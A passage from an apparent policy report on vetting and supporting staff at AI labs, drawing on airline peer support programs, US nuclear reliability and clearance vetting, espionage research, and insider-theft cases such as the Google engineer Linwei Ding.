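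6. The psychologist consults the airline's doctors or the aviation authority, who may want to see him in person. If they take him off the roster, his managers learn only that he is sick.

The program can also break confidentiality if a pilot is likely to attempt suicide, or for legal reasons, such as a crime that someone has committed or is likely to commit. It must first try to get the pilot's consent. Only the airline's medical department, the pilot's examiner or the authority can ground a pilot, not the peer or the psychologist.

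The many steps protect pilots from malicious reports and give a troubled pilot several chances to accept help. But they take time, and until the last step everyone relies on phone calls. EPPSI accepts that people with alcohol problems are often good at deflecting questions, so it wants programs to keep notes even after closing a case, since someone else may report the same pilot later. It thinks a pilot who fools a colleague is unlikely to fool a professional. That may be true of drinking, but it is less reassuring about deliberate harm, which the Germanwings co-pilot's own doctors apparently did not foresee.

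Relatives may know more than colleagues do. The BEA wanted pilots' families to be able to use these programs, and EPPSI agrees, but the European rule does not mention families.

### The wall between the program and management

The airline is legally responsible for the program and often pays for it, but must not find out who uses it. Managers sit on an oversight committee with union representatives, peers and program staff, where they see only anonymous totals, such as the number and type of cases and how many pilots returned to flying. EPPSI recommends that an independent foundation or health company run the program and control its data. It also suggests storing names and case notes in separate encrypted files that only the coordinator and the psychologist can link.

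Programs take such precautions because pilots tend to avoid help that comes from their employer. At one large European airline in the years before 2015, no more than 0.5 percent of pilots went to the occupational health department about their mental wellbeing. EPPSI estimates that up to 5 percent of pilots need some help at any given time.

Anonymity is harder to maintain at a small airline, where reporting that one captain is depressed may identify him. EPPSI advises that a program cover at least 200 to 300 pilots and that smaller airlines share a program.

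New Zealand has added a second body for medical questions. *Using Peer Support Programs and Safe Haven Programs* (2026), by New Zealand's government and the pilots' federation IFALPA, describes how a peer support trust can refer a pilot to a separate "safe haven" trust, which the aviation authority and the pilots' association founded together. Medical examiners there assess the pilot in confidence, and the case goes to the authority only if it could affect safety. This should help a pilot who does not know whether a symptom matters and is afraid to ask. It also means the peer support trust does not have to report to the authority directly.

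### EASA's 2023 evaluation

The European regulation also required EASA to review how well its measures worked. EASA began in January 2023 with online surveys for different groups, according to *EASA Survey on support programmes, psychological assessment and psychoactive substances testing* (2023) by the European Association for Aviation Psychology (EAAP). Each operator was to send a single combined reply, while any crew member could answer the crew survey.

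Franklin (2024), in *Peer Support Evaluation*, summarized the results for EASA. The operators that replied made up about 14 percent of Europe's commercial aeroplane operators and 5 percent of its helicopter operators. A very high share of them reported implementing the rules, though sometimes incompletely. Droog (2025), in *What effective mental health support looks like and how to do it?*, a presentation for EPPSI, puts the share using peer support at 93 percent.

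An airline that was breaking the rule had an obvious reason not to answer its regulator's survey. If 93 percent of the aeroplane operators that replied had peer support but only half of the others did, the share among all operators would be about 56 percent. But if large airlines were more likely to reply, the share of pilots with access to peer support could be much higher than the share of airlines offering it. It is unclear from the published summary whether either kind of airline was over- or underrepresented.

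The main obstacles were finding psychologists and peers, tight budgets, and the pandemic, which had left airlines short of managers and training capacity. Some small operators and helicopter companies had particular trouble. EASA recommended considering whether the rules were too complex for these operators and setting professional standards for psychologists in support programs.

Crew members widely supported the rules but were less sure that they worked, and some wanted better protection of their personal data. Droog reports that 63 percent of those who had never used a program trusted it. When EASA asked crew where they would turn for help, 28 percent chose a peer program and 11 percent a program without peers. Another 37 percent said it would depend on the problem, and 21 percent would avoid both their employer and their colleagues. Separating programs more strictly from management might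 persuade some of that last group to use them, but others may not want a colleague to know about their problem.

EASA concluded that it was too early to judge whether the measures worked. The rule had been in force for only about two years, and there was little information on how much anyone used the programs.

### What makes pilots willing to call

*Factors associated with approaching Pilot Peer Support* (Bråstad, Jonsäll-Harris and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey by researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institute, who recruited working pilots across Europe through unions and social media between April and September 2022. Of the 7,168 who started the anonymous questionnaire, 4,494 finished it. Sixty-nine percent said they would approach peer support if they needed it, while only 36 percent would tell their employer that they felt depressed or anxious.

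The researchers then looked at which pilots were willing to call. The table gives odds ratios, each adjusted for the other factors in the study. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of being willing (the number who would call divided by the number who would not) are twice as high as in the comparison group.

| Pilots who... | Compared with pilots who... | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Would tell their employer about depression or anxiety | Would not | 3.39 |
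| Rate their airline high on "just culture" | Rate it low | 2.65 |
| Have a guaranteed minimum salary | Have none | 1.98 |
| Get strong support from colleagues | Get little | 1.77 |
| Score above the threshold for anxiety | Score below it | 0.66 |
| Score above the threshold for depression | Score below it | 0.62 |
| Lack a permanent contract directly with the airline | Have one | 0.60 |

In a just culture, an employer does not punish honest mistakes but may still punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. The survey measured this indirectly, through questions about whether pilots got useful feedback on safety concerns and felt supported when they made safety decisions. Pay and contracts are easier to interpret. Pilots who are paid only when they fly have more to lose by admitting to a problem, so it makes sense that they would be warier of a program that might lead to time off.

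The findings on depression and anxiety are the most discouraging. Eighteen percent of the pilots scored above the depression threshold. The published figures imply that about 45 percent of those pilots would call a program, compared with about 74 percent of the rest, before adjusting for other factors. Europe introduced the programs largely for pilots with mental health problems, but these pilots are less likely than others to call.

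Some of them may have been getting help elsewhere. Depression can also make a workplace seem less fair and calling seem less worthwhile, so the survey cannot show that a fairer airline or a better contract would lead more pilots to call. The question was also hypothetical. Bråstad and colleagues concluded that peer support in its current form was not enough to get pilots to seek help, though they thought it might still prevent problems in ways their survey could not detect.

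### Do programs find hidden dangers?

The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Summary of the Evidence for Peer Support in Aviation* (2025), a paper for the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, contains the boldest claim for peer support. The federation represents transport unions, which favor these programs and often help to run them. It wrote that nearly 1 percent of people who contact a well-established program may have mental health problems severe enough to threaten safety. It argued that this shows a "direct causal link" between having a trusted program and discovering serious hidden risks.

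The federation gave no source for the 1 percent and did not explain who decided that a problem was severe enough. Even if the figure is right, it does not show how many of these pilots would have gone unnoticed without a program. Suppose 500 pilots contact a program in a year and five of them are in a dangerous state. If a doctor, a colleague or a bad simulator check would have exposed four of the five anyway, the program caught only one pilot who would otherwise have been missed, but the number could be as high as five if nobody else would have noticed them. Finding out would require comparing similar pilots with and without a program, and the federation cited no such comparison.

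Few if any of the five would be planning to crash. At the earlier rough rate of one deliberate crash per million pilots per year, each of them would have at most about a 1 in 500 chance of causing one that year. Tiredness, distraction and drinking are more likely dangers, and they are worth finding too. If the 1 percent figure holds up, at least some people in serious trouble do call.

The federation's other evidence is mostly opinion. It reports that 81 percent of flight crew were satisfied with the support and that 93 percent of larger operators saw measurable value in their programs. With smaller operators included, the second figure falls to 73 percent. The federation doesn't say what the operators measured. Droog repeats the 81 and 93 percent figures, which adds no further support for them.

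Australia and Canada's *Enhancing Safety and Performance Using Peer Support Programs* (2025), written for ICAO, says that pilots with access to peer support are more likely to have good mental wellbeing. It cites one study for this, Santilhano, Bor and Hewitt's *The Role of Peer Support and Its Contribution as an Effective Response* (2019), which consisted of nine interviews in South Africa, six of them with airline pilots who were peers or flight operations managers. Such interviews can show what people value in a program, but not whether pilots who have one are healthier. New Zealand and IFALPA made almost the same claim in September 2026 without citing any study. Australia and Canada did warn, however, that what some organizations call peer support may not be safe or effective.

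### Why prevented harm is hard to measure

User satisfaction doesn't show that a program reduced risk, because a satisfied caller may have been in no danger or may have talked about his divorce but hidden his drinking. Surveys of users also leave out everyone who was too frightened to call. A rise in calls could mean that pilots trust the program more or that more of them are unhappy. Droog reports that 76 percent of cases in one dataset needed no referral, which could mean that the peers helped or that they missed problems.

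Evaluating a program by counting crashes would take far too long. Europe has a little over 40,000 commercial pilots, so the rough estimate implies one deliberate crash there every 25 years. The chance of a decade without one would be about 67 percent with no program and about 82 percent with a program that halved the risk, so ten years without a deliberate crash would be very weak evidence that a program works.

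More common outcomes would be better measures, such as how soon pilots with depression get treatment, how many return to work, and how many have a safety incident. But a confidential program cannot give researchers the names they would need to check medical files or incident reports. If a pilot calls in March and makes a serious error in June, nobody outside the program can connect the two. Some programs keep no notes at all. Europe also required every airline to offer a program, which left researchers there without an obvious comparison group.

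*Recommended Practices Related to Data Collection in Aviation Peer Support Programs* (Hoffman, De Rooy and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the case for peer support in aviation still rests on expert opinion, and proposes ethical guidelines for collecting better data. EPPSI suggests recording the type of problem and the pilot's sex, rank and whether they fly long-haul or short-haul, but omitting aircraft type and home base because these could identify the pilot.

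Anonymous surveys of a whole workforce would avoid much of the difficulty because they don't require identifying who called. An airline could ask its pilots about depression, treatment and concealment before starting a program and again two years later, then compare the change with that at an airline that had not yet started one. This could show whether fewer pilots were hiding an illness, though not whether the program prevented a crash.

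### HIMS, where treatment comes with monitoring

American pilots with alcohol or drug problems can enter a much stricter program. The Human Intervention Motivation Study (HIMS) is a rehabilitation program that began in 1974. According to the National Academies' *Substance Misuse Programs in Commercial Aviation* (2023), the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, created it with the FAA and the airlines. HIMS identifies pilots who misuse alcohol or drugs, assesses and treats them, monitors them afterwards and helps them if they relapse. In the limited data available to the National Academies, more than 90 percent of participants had an alcohol use disorder.

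Besides using laboratory tests, HIMS has strong leverage over participants because they must stay sober to keep flying. The encyclopedia article *Legal challenges to the Human Intervention Motivation Study* reports that monitoring lasts for life under a 2020 FAA policy, and that people involved in the program have attributed its results to this leverage over careers.

Supporters claim a success rate of 85 percent, according to a companion article, *Human Intervention Motivation Study*. If success means never relapsing, about 15 percent of pilots relapse. But the figure depends on which pilots the program counts. Suppose 100 pilots start treatment, 80 return to flying, and 68 of those 80 stay sober. The success rate is then 85 percent among pilots who returned to flying and 68 percent among all who started treatment.

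HIMS may work well, but after half a century it has no reliable relapse rate, and nobody outside the program has been able to check its claims of success. Congress ordered an independent review in 2018, and the review's sponsors and the FAA presumed that HIMS was a model for other transport workers. The National Academies found that missing information limited what they could conclude and left the claims of success uncertain. The same encyclopedia article reports that the FAA and the pilots' union had declined to provide data. AeroSafety World's *Prescribing a Treatment Upgrade* (2023) reports that the reviewers called for better data collection, more transparency and more personalized treatment.

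Strict monitoring also has drawbacks that may discourage pilots from admitting to a drinking problem. Participants pay for their own tests, which cost between $8,000 and $15,000 in the first year. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If a pilot took a test every month and each had a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly detecting alcohol, a sober pilot would have about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in five years.

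### People who want help and people hiding a purpose

Peer support depends on someone wanting help, or on someone else noticing that they need it. Of the insiders an AI lab might worry about, it is therefore best suited to employees in crisis, though the Karolinska survey suggests that many people with symptoms won't use it. The Germanwings co-pilot apparently never used the peer support available to him.

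Peer support could also reach some employees before they become dangerous. Someone with gambling debts might get financial advice before a recruiter offers money, and someone facing blackmail might tell a colleague if they trusted that they wouldn't lose their job for it. An employee with a grievance may want to talk about it, and a good listener might calm them. But a person who has decided that sabotage is morally right doesn't see that decision as a problem they need help with.

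Spies and thieves have no reason to call a peer support program. If a colleague reports one, the peer will ask questions designed for people in denial about a drinking problem or an illness, and a calm employee with a prepared explanation could end the inquiry in one conversation. HIMS can use laboratory tests to catch a participant who lies about drinking, but no such test can detect a plan to steal model weights.

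A spy might exploit the program, though, by volunteering as a peer. Peers learn which colleagues are in debt, drinking heavily or having an affair, and a foreign intelligence service looking for people to recruit would want that information. Encrypting the files would not keep it from a spy who was a peer. An AI lab would need to vet its peers at least as carefully as the staff they support.

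## Vetting for nuclear, intelligence and biological work

Airlines worry mainly about pilots who are ill. Governments that keep nuclear weapons, classified files and dangerous pathogens also have to worry about spies and thieves, and they vet staff more strictly than any airline does.

### The Human Reliability Program, step by step

The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, requires special certification for anyone with access to a nuclear explosive or the most sensitive quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004) sets out the rules. Before nominating any other kind of job for the program, managers must check whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary, and use those controls if feasible.

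A candidate needs a "Q" clearance, the department's equivalent of top secret, and then goes through five steps:

1. The candidate's supervisor looks for 13 kinds of concern. They include repeated money trouble, deceit, hostility to colleagues, unusual stress and marked changes in mood.
2. A doctor reviews the candidate's health, and a psychologist gives a written test and an interview. Both must first receive a description of what the job involves.
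3. The candidate takes drug and alcohol tests. Anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible.
4. A program manager considers the results and makes a recommendation, as the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* explains. A security specialist reviews the candidate's file, and some jobs also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph.
5. A senior official decides. Any doubt counts against the candidate.

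Staff repeat the process every year, though the written psychological test is required only every third year. They also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and must appear within two hours of being notified. Between reviews, they must report any condition they have that needs medication or treatment, and any behavior by a certified colleague that suggests unreliability.

Anyone who has been off sick for five or more consecutive days must see the program's doctor or psychologist in person before returning to normal duties. The Germanwings co-pilot returned from a week of sick leave the day before the crash. Under the nuclear rule, he would have had to see a company doctor first. The doctor would have had a reason to question him, though he might have lied.

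Suppose a technician who handles plutonium starts missing shifts and losing her temper, and a colleague reports it. If her supervisor reasonably believes she is unreliable, he must stop her sensitive work at once, bar her from the material even under escort, and tell the program manager within 24 hours. She receives written notice within five business days. The removal is a precaution, not a finding that she is unfit, and does not by itself justify cutting her pay or benefits.

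The program manager then investigates. If the technician is going through a divorce and is still reliable, she goes back to work. Otherwise the case goes to senior officials, who can reinstate her, extend the removal while she gets treatment, or revoke her certification. If they revoke it, they must give reasons and tell her how to seek a review. Staff who return after treatment for drug or alcohol problems face unannounced tests and counseling for three years.

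The armed forces run a similar scheme under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025), commanders suspend anyone suspected of suicidal behavior until a mental health assessment is complete. A suspension lasts up to three months, and commanders can extend it to a year. A more senior official must approve permanent removal, called decertification.

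Published figures on removals are mostly old. In 1975, according to Pentagon figures given to Congress, the military decertified about 5,000 of roughly 120,000 people, or about 4 percent. The recorded reasons included drug and alcohol abuse, negligence, criminal convictions and mental or physical conditions. At that rate, the example lab would remove eight of its 200 most trusted staff every year. Its rate would probably be lower, because an AI lab employs fewer very young people than the military did in 1975. The reasons matter more than the rate because they describe people who might make a dangerous mistake or lose control, and only rarely people with a hostile plan.

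The program both encourages and discourages honesty. It protects employees' pay during a temporary removal, which makes it easier to admit a problem and is what pilots' groups have wanted from aviation regulators. But it also resolves every doubt against the employee, which makes admitting a problem riskier. As with pilots, drug tests work even on people who lie, but much of the medical review depends on honest answers.

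Nobody has measured how much these programs reduce theft or sabotage. No US nuclear weapon is known to have been stolen, but guards, locks and a rule against working alone also protect the weapons, so it is unclear how much screening has contributed.

### Clearances and continuous vetting

Most people who handle classified information hold a security clearance, which an agency grants after vetting them, but are not in a reliability program. Vetting takes time, so agencies often let people start work before it is finished. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform, reports that about 80 percent of workers undergoing vetting can begin after partial checks, such as fingerprints and a clean application form (*Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, 2026).

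The government used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances about every five years. In the early 2020s it replaced most of these reviews with continuous vetting, which combines automated record checks with investigations when something turns up. An arrest or a large unpaid debt can now produce an alert within days or weeks instead of years. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs the main service and has about 4.18 million people enrolled, according to its *Mission Fact Sheet Personnel Vetting* (2025).

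Reviewers sort the alerts and send some of them for investigation. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the number of these investigations still open rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the spring quarter of 2026. The higher figure is about 0.65 percent of the people enrolled. The same share at the example lab would be 13 of its 2,000 staff. The backlog is only a rough guide to how many people give cause for concern, because it also grows when investigators are slow.

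The council separates alerts about issues already reported from alerts that were new to the government, and it considers the new ones useful. But it does not publish how many alerts ended in a suspended or revoked clearance, or how many exposed a spy. Official alert counts therefore measure the system's activity but show very little about how well it finds dangerous people.

Even the basic counts may be wrong. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked seven agencies' data for the same quarter of 2024 and found that 86 percent of the continuous vetting data was inaccurate or incomplete. Across all eight kinds of clearance data it reviewed, more than 60 percent was unreliable.

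A slow system also harms employees who pose no threat. LaToya Coleman of the defense contractor MANTECH complained that unresolved alerts had kept staff from moving to new jobs or programs, according to ExecutiveGov. Contractors want the agency to publish expected processing times and let their own security officers help resolve alerts.

Continuous vetting works best for problems that leave an official record, unlike a grudge against a manager or a friendly conversation with a recruiter.

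### When spies turned

The best public research on American spies comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Pentagon set up in 1986 after learning that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had spied for about 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) used public sources to study 209 Americans who had committed or attempted espionage and related crimes. Of the 207 with data on how they began, 120 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited 30.

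Very few spies seem to have taken their jobs in order to spy. In the early 1990s, psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed imprisoned spies for a government research effort called Project Slammer. Fischer reports in *Espionage* that none of the 30 they had interviewed by then had entered a position of trust intending to spy.

The Slammer interviews included no one who had joined in order to spy, but this is limited evidence that such spies are rare. If they made up 5 percent of all spies, a random sample of 30 would still contain none of them about one time in five. The sample also wasn't random, because it included only spies who had been caught and had agreed to talk. At least three Americans whom Cuba had recruited before they got their most valuable jobs were still free at the time.

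Herbig describes how Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student in Washington. Velazquez then recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, and in 1985 the two traveled secretly to Cuba for training that included practice polygraphs. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and spied for 17 years. Kendall Myers, whom Cuba also recruited, took a State Department job after his handlers told him to look for work that would give him access to secrets. He and his wife spied for three decades.

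Most known spies began spying after they were hired, but some of the most damaging had already sided with another country when they applied. Hiring checks can occasionally stop such people. China paid Glenn Shriver, a young American, to apply to the CIA, and he lied during his final screening interviews in 2010. He went to prison without getting the job. The public record does not make clear whether the interviews exposed him or the CIA already suspected him.

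Recruits have also been much harder to catch early than volunteers. In the PERSEREC data that Fischer describes, the authorities stopped 44 percent of volunteers before they passed anything on, but only 7 percent of recruits. Volunteers have to find a buyer, and may telephone an embassy that the FBI is watching, while recruits already have a buyer and usually someone to teach them how to stay hidden.

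### Which crises came first

*Psychology of Espionage*, an article on the CIA's website, attributes spying to a combination of personality, a personal crisis, and opportunity, which includes access to an interested buyer. People with certain personality problems tend to have more crises, and a skilled recruiter can make spying look like a safe way out of one. A later CIA article, *Psych of Leaking Espionage*, still treats a life crisis as essential to the decision but argues that the internet has made opportunity much easier to find.

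Herbig's data give some idea of which crises are most common. The table covers problems reported in public sources, and one person can appear in several rows.

| Reported before the espionage began | People | Share of the 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Greed or a strong wish for money | 36 | 17% |
| Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| An extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
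| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| A conflict, personal or at work, that seemed to set it off | 16 | 8% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |

These shares are probably too low, since newspapers and court papers often leave out a spy's private life. Some could be too high, because reporters covering a spy look for debts and affairs. Only 16 people (8 percent) reportedly changed their behavior radically before they began spying. Another warning sign, unexplained wealth, appeared in 44 people after they began, but by then they were usually already passing on secrets.

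Grievance was a common motive among people who volunteered to spy. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, which uses a PERSEREC-style database of 148 cases, found disgruntlement or revenge among the motives of 36 percent of volunteers and 17 percent of those recruited by foreign intelligence. Coercion was rare, playing a part in six of the 30 cases in which a foreign service recruited the spy and in none of the volunteers' cases.

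*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied a narrower group, 83 people convicted of removing material from the Defense Department. Before their arrest, 65 of them (78 percent) had shown at least one of ten warning signs drawn from methods for preventing violent attacks. The signs cover worrying statements and interests, planning, major life events, and concern among people close to the offender. In 32 cases, someone had noticed troubling behavior. Nearly a quarter of the 83 had talked about what they were doing with someone other than a handler or accomplice.

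The official grounds for denying a clearance matched these offenders' behavior less well. Money trouble, alcohol and drugs were among the grounds that matched least often, while foreign ties, dishonest conduct and mishandling of protected information matched most often. The result on money trouble seems to contradict Herbig's finding on debt, but the two studies covered different people and coded them differently, and a debt can be stressful without being serious enough to cost someone a clearance. A lab that relied on credit checks would have found nothing unusual about most of these people.

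Most of the 83 carried the material out of the door, often in a bag. Brian Regan, whom the FBI arrested in 2001, took out more than 20,000 pages in his gym bag. Random bag searches might have stopped him, whatever his motives.

### The missing harmless majority

Among the Defense Department offenders, 78 percent showed the signs, but as with the pilots, nobody counted how many harmless colleagues showed them too, and major life events happen to everyone. If 10 percent of harmless staff at the example lab showed at least one of the ten signs in a given period, the lab would flag an average of 1.6 of its two dangerous people and about 200 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 percent of those flagged would be dangerous. If 40 percent of harmless staff showed a sign, the lab would flag about 800 of them.

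Fischer makes one of the few comparisons between spies and loyal staff. Thirty-nine percent of the spies in the larger database had foreign relatives, which Fischer says was substantially more than among cleared personnel in general, though he gives no figure for that group. In most cases, however, the relative played no role in the recruitment, and most of the relatives came from friendly countries, which is evidence against treating foreign family as a danger. At an AI lab, where many of the best researchers were born abroad, a rule based on foreign family would flag a large part of the workforce.

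Agencies could test the warning signs better by comparing spies with randomly chosen employees. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, the CIA surveyed 1,790 such employees to establish a baseline, according to *Psychology of Espionage*. The government could also take convicted spies' vetting files from before they began spying, mix them with those of random colleagues, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcome to pick out the spies. Such a study would still miss spies who haven't been caught, but it would show whether the signs have any value without hindsight.

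Vetting also misses people who don't hold a clearance. Sixty-two of Herbig's 209 offenders had none when they began offending, and 21 of those relied on an accomplice who had access. A lab that vetted only the 200 people who can reach its model weights would learn nothing about their spouses or about colleagues without that access.

### Ames, Ivins and Teixeira

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he offered secrets to the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985. He was facing a costly divorce and growing debts. He betrayed many of the agency's Soviet sources, at least ten of whom were executed, and received more than $2 million.

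Aldrich Ames's colleagues at the CIA knew that he drank heavily and was careless with secrets. He bought a $540,000 house in cash and drove a Jaguar on a government salary. A colleague reported his spending in 1989, but the CIA was slow to examine his finances and too readily believed his story that the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. He also passed two polygraphs while spying, which is consistent with the National Research Council's doubts about using them to screen staff. The FBI arrested him in February 1994. A Senate inquiry that year harshly criticized the agency for tolerating an officer with so many known problems.

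Ames would be harder to miss now, because continuous vetting looks for this sort of unexplained wealth. But the CIA already had information about his house, and no one had the job of checking how he had paid for it. An alert is not much better than a colleague's report if no one follows it up.

Bruce Ivins was an Army microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Ivins had done it alone. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. Scientists who reviewed the laboratory evidence in 2011 said it could not by itself prove where the spores came from.

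Whether or not Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, he should have worried his employer, the Army. In 2000 he emailed a former colleague about his paranoid thoughts and told a counselor about a plan to poison a young woman. A panel of behavioral experts with access to his psychiatric records concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a clearance, and that the Army could have found it in his medical records if anyone had pursued it. He kept his access to dangerous pathogens until late 2007, when the FBI was already investigating him.

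The Ivins case is the strongest argument for looking at medical records, but it supports only a narrow search. His file reportedly contained a plan to kill someone, which is far rarer and more alarming than a diagnosis of depression. A reviewer who looked only for threats and violent plans might have flagged him and few others.

Jack Teixeira, a junior technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared hundreds of pages of secrets with friends on Discord, a chat service, apparently to impress them. His unit noticed worrying behavior by him several times. His school had suspended him over remarks about weapons, and local police had refused him a firearms permit because of those remarks. He still received a top secret clearance in 2021.

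In September 2022 a colleague saw him taking notes on classified intelligence that he did not need for his work. His supervisors told him to stop, and the next month they ordered him to end his "deep dives" into intelligence. In early 2023 someone again found him viewing material unrelated to his job. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of his superiors had deliberately not told security officials all they knew, and that a full report could have cut off his access months earlier. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

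Teixeira does not fit neatly into any of the usual kinds of insider. He was not working for a state, selling anything or, as far as is known, taking revenge. A check for debts, foreign contacts or depression could have cleared him, but anyone paying attention could have seen from his behavior with classified files that he was a risk.

Coworkers have long been reluctant to report one another. Herbig describes a 1994 survey in which Americans split evenly between those who would report a colleague's security violation at once and those who would first urge the colleague to stop. The actual reporting rate was extremely low. In later focus groups, people with clearances said they would report serious behavior plainly connected to security, such as keeping classified papers at home, but were reluctant to report drinking or a failing marriage. PERSEREC therefore drew up a short list of the most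 serious behaviors. Teixeira's note-taking would have been a good candidate for such a list, but his superiors had seen it. A clearer list would probably have helped only if they had also expected consequences for ignoring it.

### Bunn and Sagan's lessons

Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford, who study nuclear security, collected failures like these in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They drew ten lessons, most of them about assumptions that organizations make:

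- Managers assume that serious insiders exist only in other organizations.
- They expect background checks to solve the problem.
- They expect people to recognize warning signs and act on them.
- They plan for one insider and ignore the possibility of several working together.
- They rely on a single protective measure.
- They overlook the effects of a bad workplace and of disgruntled employees.
- They forget that insiders know the security measures and can work around them.
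- They assume that staff follow the security rules.
- They consider only malicious acts and ignore honest mistakes.
- They concentrate on prevention and neglect limiting the damage.

Two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984, although she had been warned of a danger from within her guard. They were close enough to kill her because vetting had made them trusted. In 1992, a worker at a Russian nuclear plant stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts. He knew how much loss the plant wrote off as normal waste, and he stayed below that. A more precise scale might have helped detect the theft, but a personality test would not have helped much. An AI engineer who knew what volume of outgoing data triggers an alarm could copy model weights in the same way.

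Later events have supported the warning about background checks. Aaron Alexis, a defense contractor's employee, had passed repeated investigations before he shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. Herbig notes that he had consulted medical and security staff about his mental health in the month before the shooting.

Bunn and Sagan deliberately chose failures, which can show how a defense breaks down but not how often it works. If a supervisor at a weapons laboratory notices an employee's debts and helps him get advice, and this keeps him from selling secrets, nobody writes a case study because nobody knows he would otherwise have sold them.

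### Why a biosecurity board rejected psychological screening

After Ivins's death, the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether everyone who works with the most dangerous pathogens should enter a reliability program like the nuclear ones. The board's 2009 report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, advised against a new national program. The board found little evidence that such programs reduce the insider threat, too little to justify the burden on research institutions. It also found little evidence that psychological tests can predict who will become dangerous, and it feared that intrusive screening would drive scientists out of the field, leaving fewer people to develop vaccines and treatments.

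The FBI already checked researchers against criminal, immigration and terrorism records before they could handle these pathogens. The board proposed that laboratories strengthen this screening by checking references properly, watching for changes in behavior and making it normal for colleagues to raise concerns.

Unlike the board, the experts who studied Ivins's psychiatric records two years later tended to want employers to look harder at the mental health of people in such jobs. But they were answering a different question, because they had one man's file and knew what the FBI believed he had done. The board had to recommend a rule for thousands of scientists, almost all of them harmless, without knowing which of them, if any, would carry out an attack. An AI lab deciding how to vet its staff is in the board's position.

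## Known insider cases at AI companies

Few insider cases are known at AI and technology companies, and many are only accusations. Seven cases have enough public detail to compare. Two of these ended in convictions, and the other five rest on criminal charges, lawsuits or an employer's account.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. Three years later he began copying the company's secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he pasted material from internal files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. These steps helped him get past Google's leak-detection software. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500 files, which covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands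 of them.

About three weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. He spent nearly five months in China from October 2022 and helped the start-up raise money while he was there. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company, and he did not tell Google about either company.

Google noticed the engineer in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He was in China that day, but a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance to make it look as if he was in the office. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports that the colleague did this on three days that week, at his request.

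Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

Google already had the logs and a reason to read them on 8 December, and the same search then might have limited the damage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the engineer downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. The investigator had already questioned him by then.

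In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding meant or knew his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which suggests that stealing from Google for a year did not take much skill.

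On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Reports of his fine differ. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). He is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

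### Engineers accused of taking code with them

In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued an engineer who had joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 he renamed and compressed files containing trade secrets, copied them from his work laptop to storage he controlled, and deleted logs to hide the copying. That day he had received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

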